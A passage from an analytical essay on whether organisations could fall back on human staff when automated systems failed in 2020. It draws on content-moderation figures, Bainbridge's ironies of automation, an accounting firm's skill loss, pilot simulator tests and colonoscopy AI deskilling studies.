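| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |

The figures for the first half of the year come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. The third-quarter figures come from Rosen's (2020) *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* and, for suicide posts on Facebook, from Silicon Republic's *Facebook claims hate speech amounts to around 0.1pc of content viewed*.

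Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed the drop to the shortage of reviewers. Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to judge these two kinds of content. Reviewers also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. Losing a reviewer can therefore reduce removals by many more than that person would have made. If each image a reviewer confirms lets the software find 20 copies, 1,000 fewer reviews mean up to 21,000 fewer removals.

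The recovery supports Rosen's explanation. Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury content returned to 1.3 million as reviewers came back and reached 3.4 million in the last quarter of 2020, an increase the company attributed to more reviewer capacity, according to Neowin's *Facebook saw a drop in hate speech prevalence during Q4 2020*. But 3.4 million is far above the level before the shutdown, so something else must have contributed. On Facebook, the number had already fallen from about 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were missing for only the last few weeks. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* shows that it later revised some of its 2020 figures for suicide content on Facebook.

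The shortage of reviewers also affected appeals. YouTube had moved reviewers to them, but Facebook told users who disagreed with a removal that it probably wouldn't look at the post again. Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Instagram users had successfully appealed against about 16,200 removals for child nudity and exploitation in the first quarter, while Instagram restored only 10 items in that category in the second. Instagram was removing half as much by then, but that can't account for a drop of more than 99%, so most of the difference must be mistakes that nobody corrected.

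The company also lost part of its ability to measure the damage. It estimates how often users see forbidden content by sampling views and checking how many break the rules. For the second quarter of 2020, it published no such estimate for violent content or adult nudity because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. For suicide content, it could report only that fewer than 0.05% of views broke the rules, a figure that would have stayed the same even if the true share had risen from 0.01% to 0.04%.

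### When one event takes away the people

YouTube's models made more mistakes mainly because the company used them more aggressively and fewer people checked the results. The models had not broken down the way the demand forecasts had. They may have misclassified videos about coronavirus rumors, which were new, but nothing in the company's account suggests that people's changed habits had made the models much less accurate.

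The case still shows a weakness in any plan to fall back on people, who may be unavailable when the model fails. Suppose a firm's model fails badly in one year out of 20, and its reviewers are unavailable equally often. If the two are unrelated, both happen in the same year once in 400 years (1/20 × 1/20). But if half of the model's failures come from events that also keep staff away, it happens once in 40 years. A pandemic is such an event, and fraud teams faced more alerts with fewer people in 2020.

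YouTube's reviewers still had the skills and authority that a fallback needs, but they had no place where they were allowed to do the work. That problem is easier to solve in advance than a shortage of trained people, and many of Facebook's reviewers were working from home by August. A company that had arranged secure home access before the pandemic might have lost its reviewers for days instead of months, although few people would want reviewers looking at images of child abuse in a shared apartment.

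A long absence would also have made the models worse, because they learn from reviewers' rulings. If a creator doesn't appeal a removal, YouTube may never find out whether it was right, and creators didn't appeal about 97% of removals in the second quarter. A model trained on those records would learn to repeat its own mistakes. Having people check a small random sample of removals could prevent this, and would also have let YouTube estimate how many of the 11.4 million were wrong.

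## Whether staff still had the skills and tools to work without the models

A firm needs skills, staff, tools, data and authority to take over from a failed model, but few accounts from 2020 describe whether firms had them. YouTube's reviewers almost certainly still had the skills, because they had been judging videos until the week the company sent them home. A buyer who has spent years checking a model's inputs instead of placing orders may have lost them.

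### What firms said at the time

The most direct statement comes from the consultancy Bain, which advised companies early in the pandemic on correcting their demand forecasts. It wrote that the more a company had replaced people with automation in its forecasting, the more work it would have to do to correct the forecasts. Bain gives no figures to support this judgment and doesn't compare companies with more and less automation. Highly automated companies may have had more to do because their forecasts were worse that spring, or because they had fewer people left who could fix them. Only the second reason concerns whether companies could still work without the models.

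Bain advised companies to put a senior manager in charge, ideally someone who ran forecasting or used to. The advice assumes that such a person still worked there. Bain also told companies to concentrate on the 20% of forecasts that account for 80% of the value. For a retailer with 50,000 products, that is still 10,000 forecasts, which would take 21 people a full week at five minutes each. Bain's later commentary on repairing models relied on "the analyst in charge" to check the results and did not discuss companies that no longer had one.

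The other cases provide only limited evidence, such as Amazon's smaller buying teams and some banks' trouble keeping skilled staff. This suggests that some firms had too few people, but it doesn't show whether the remaining staff could still do the job without the models. The argument that skills had faded therefore relies mostly on research into other kinds of work.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people who supervise an automatic system may be badly prepared to take over from it. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the system and step in when it fails.

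Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may be a beginner again. Beginners tend to make too large a change, then correct too far the other way. The loss of skill matters more because something has usually gone wrong with the plant when an operator takes over, so the work requires more skill than on a normal day.

Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn to run a system by acting and seeing what happens. Watching the system doesn't help much either, since even a motivated person can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour, and operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

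Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. An operator who has to act within seconds can't do this. This part of the argument applies less to business, because a retailer usually has at least a day before the next order.

If Bainbridge is right, the organizations best able to fall back on human judgment in 2020 were those whose staff had kept doing some of the work themselves. Fraud reviewers, credit analysts at some car lenders, and the nurses and doctors at Michigan's hospital had all done so. The organizations most at risk would have been those whose software had run well for years without staff stepping in.

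### An accounting firm that forgot a task

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed case of the same problem in office work, based on 25 interviews with 16 people. The case is an accounting firm in northern Europe with almost 1,000 employees, called AccComp in the paper.

AccComp's accountants keep track of the machines, buildings and cars that its clients own. The work is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, the accounts show €20,000 of depreciation and the tax returns show €43,750 (€25,000 + €18,750). An accountant has to record the €23,750 difference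 and do the same for every other asset. Unrecorded differences build up over the years and become hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought software for this work. It appears to have followed programmed tax rules rather than using machine learning. Accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Accountants could also view explanations of the calculations but rarely did. One of them said, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself."

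The firm tried to preserve the knowledge by appointing one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. But two colleagues who were legally responsible for the reports still relied on the software. One often stopped paying attention during the internal sessions because the software would handle any new rules, and the other pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

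In 2015 AccComp's managers, who didn't realize how much the staff depended on the software, replaced it with a single system for all accounting. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The one who had kept up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The old software had always done it, and some of the accountants hadn't known that it needed doing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, reports that these entries were missing for two years. It also describes one accountant who had done the work by hand before the software arrived but had forgotten how, and another who had joined later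 and had never learned.

AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing amounts with a spreadsheet model. Meanwhile, the accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out what it had been doing. The firm ran workshops on sample cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. AccComp then tried again to automate some of the repetitive work.

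The firm made this recovery under fairly good conditions. It had chosen when to switch, its vendor was free to help, and tax law provided a right answer to check against. A retailer that lost its forecasts in March 2020 had none of these advantages, and its vendor might have been busy with other customers in the same trouble. But the retailer would have noticed its mistakes sooner, because an empty shelf is visible the same day.

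Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. The software saves time, so staff stop keeping track of what it does. Their knowledge fades, which makes the manual task look harder and the software more necessary. Managers see good results and stop enforcing the training. The explanation fits the case well, but the researchers built it from this case, so the fit doesn't test it. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody had measured their skills before the software arrived.

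### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested pilots more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand. While arriving at an airport on autopilot, they strayed from their assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases and from their assigned altitude in 1 of 48. Without the autopilot or the display that shows them how to steer, they strayed from their speed in 7 cases and from their altitude in 5. The differences were not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practiced flying this way.

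The pilots did much worse when they had to work out for themselves where they were and what to do next. The researchers took away the flight computer, which normally follows the route, and had them navigate with radio beacons, approach the runway and then abandon the landing.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
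| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without making this kind of error. Nearly all the pilots could operate the radio equipment, so the errors did not come from forgetting which buttons to press.

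The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five drifted off their altitude, as did seven others.

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills better. The causation could also run the other way, because a pilot who finds navigation easy may have less trouble staying focused.

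The study didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Navigating by radio may be harder than holding a speed, so the gap between the two doesn't prove that one skill faded more. Casner and colleagues point to better evidence from 1971, when researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

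Almost all the work of a buyer, an underwriter or a fraud analyst is more like navigating than steering. Retail staff probably won't forget how to enter an order, but they may forget how to judge what the order should be, or that a certain check exists, as happened at AccComp.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The studies of pilots and accountants involved conventional automation. Newer evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with almost 28 years' experience on average, at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers then used the AI on some days and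 not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after the doctors began using it.

In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower.

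The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous. This is weak evidence, because advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors accepted that they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

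A habit would matter less than a lost skill if doctors could drop it quickly, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they can. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

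| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two results can both be right. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skills because they never relied on the software, since it didn't improve their results.

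The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of a few percentage points. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. By the usual formula, a study needs nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The experienced doctors performed fewer than 1,100, and the less experienced ones performed only 476 after the AI was gone.

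For a firm whose model fails overnight, the Polish study is the closer match, because the firm's staff were using the model until the day before. The Norwegian study is a better guide to how well those staff might be working some months later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

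### From one person to a whole firm

A firm can lose the ability to work without its models even if no employee forgets anything, because experienced people leave. Suppose 15% of a 20-person team leave each year, and their replacements learn only the automated process. After three years, about 12 members of the team have done the job by hand. That number falls to about six after seven years and about four after ten.

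A firm can also cope when most of its staff have forgotten how to do a task manually, if a few remember and can teach the others. AccComp had one such person, but lost them when they were most needed. Written instructions can partly substitute for that knowledge, and work best for tasks with fixed rules, like AccComp's. Bainbridge warned that procedures can't cover every unfamiliar event, so someone still has to fill the gaps. For example, a manual written in 2019 would not have covered how much flour to order in a lockdown.

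A firm can lose its old tools even if it keeps the staff who know how to use them. AccComp's accountants could reconstruct the old calculations partly because they could still open the program. If the firm had deleted it, they would have had only the manual and the law. Whichever is scarcer, skilled staff or working tools, generally limits how much work a firm can do without its models. If nine planners can each forecast 200 products a day by hand, but only four can log in to the old ordering screen, they can place orders for 800 products a day instead of 1,800.

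Staff at many firms may still have had the skills to work without models in 2020 because the models were fairly new. Banks, for instance, had used their new loss models for only about two years, and their staff had lived through the change. Bainbridge described a similar situation in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated plants and there was concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators wouldn't have. But some automation was older, such as at Amazon, which had fully automated some of its buying around 2014. Staff could also forget work they had once done, as the accountant at AccComp did.

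The protection also weakens as staff leave. If a firm automated in 2017 and had the staff turnover in the example, 12 of its 20 planners could remember the manual process in 2020, but only about five could in 2026. Some of the others may have learned it when they took over from the models during the pandemic, but they have had years to forget it.

### Keeping a fallback in working order

Aviation regulators limit how long pilots can go without practice. Pilots who haven't flown for six months may not fly on instruments alone, while the limit for flying by sight without passengers is almost two years. The stricter limit applies to the flying that demands more thought, in line with the 1971 experiment. Many airlines also let pilots switch off the automation occasionally to practice.

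Deadlines like these can miss the skill that matters. The pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet none had been practicing radio navigation. Similarly, a loan officer who approves a hundred of a model's recommendations a day may not be practicing underwriting. Training for failures didn't clearly help the pilots, since those who had practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. This may be because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

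In medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They propose that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off and that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The Polish results raise a doubt about the first proposal. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than any drill would provide, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Measuring unaided performance would at least reveal a decline, whatever the cause.

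Firms could give staff practice without the models, and test how well they did, more easily than hospitals could. A retailer could pick 1% of its products at random each week and have planners forecast them before seeing the model's numbers. If the planners' average error is 40% and the model's is 30%, using the planners' forecasts for those products raises overall error only from 30% to 30.1%. The planners get practice and quick feedback, and the firm finds out how much accuracy it would lose without the model. It also learns whether the spreadsheets, data feeds and logins still work.

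Working through ordinary weeks doesn't prepare anyone for a lockdown. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. But retailers have one extreme case on record, and they could give planners who joined later the sales data and news from March 2020, one day at a time, and ask them what to order.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. AccComp's arrangement was arguably an example, because making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules gave the others a reason to stop doing so.

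Relying on managers' beliefs about their own fallback would also be risky. The head of AccComp's accounting center knew the fixed-asset rules well and was surprised to find that her accountants didn't. If surveyed in 2014, she would probably have said that the firm could manage without its software. A more reliable test would have been to switch the software off for a week while the vendor and the one accountant who knew the rules were still there to help.
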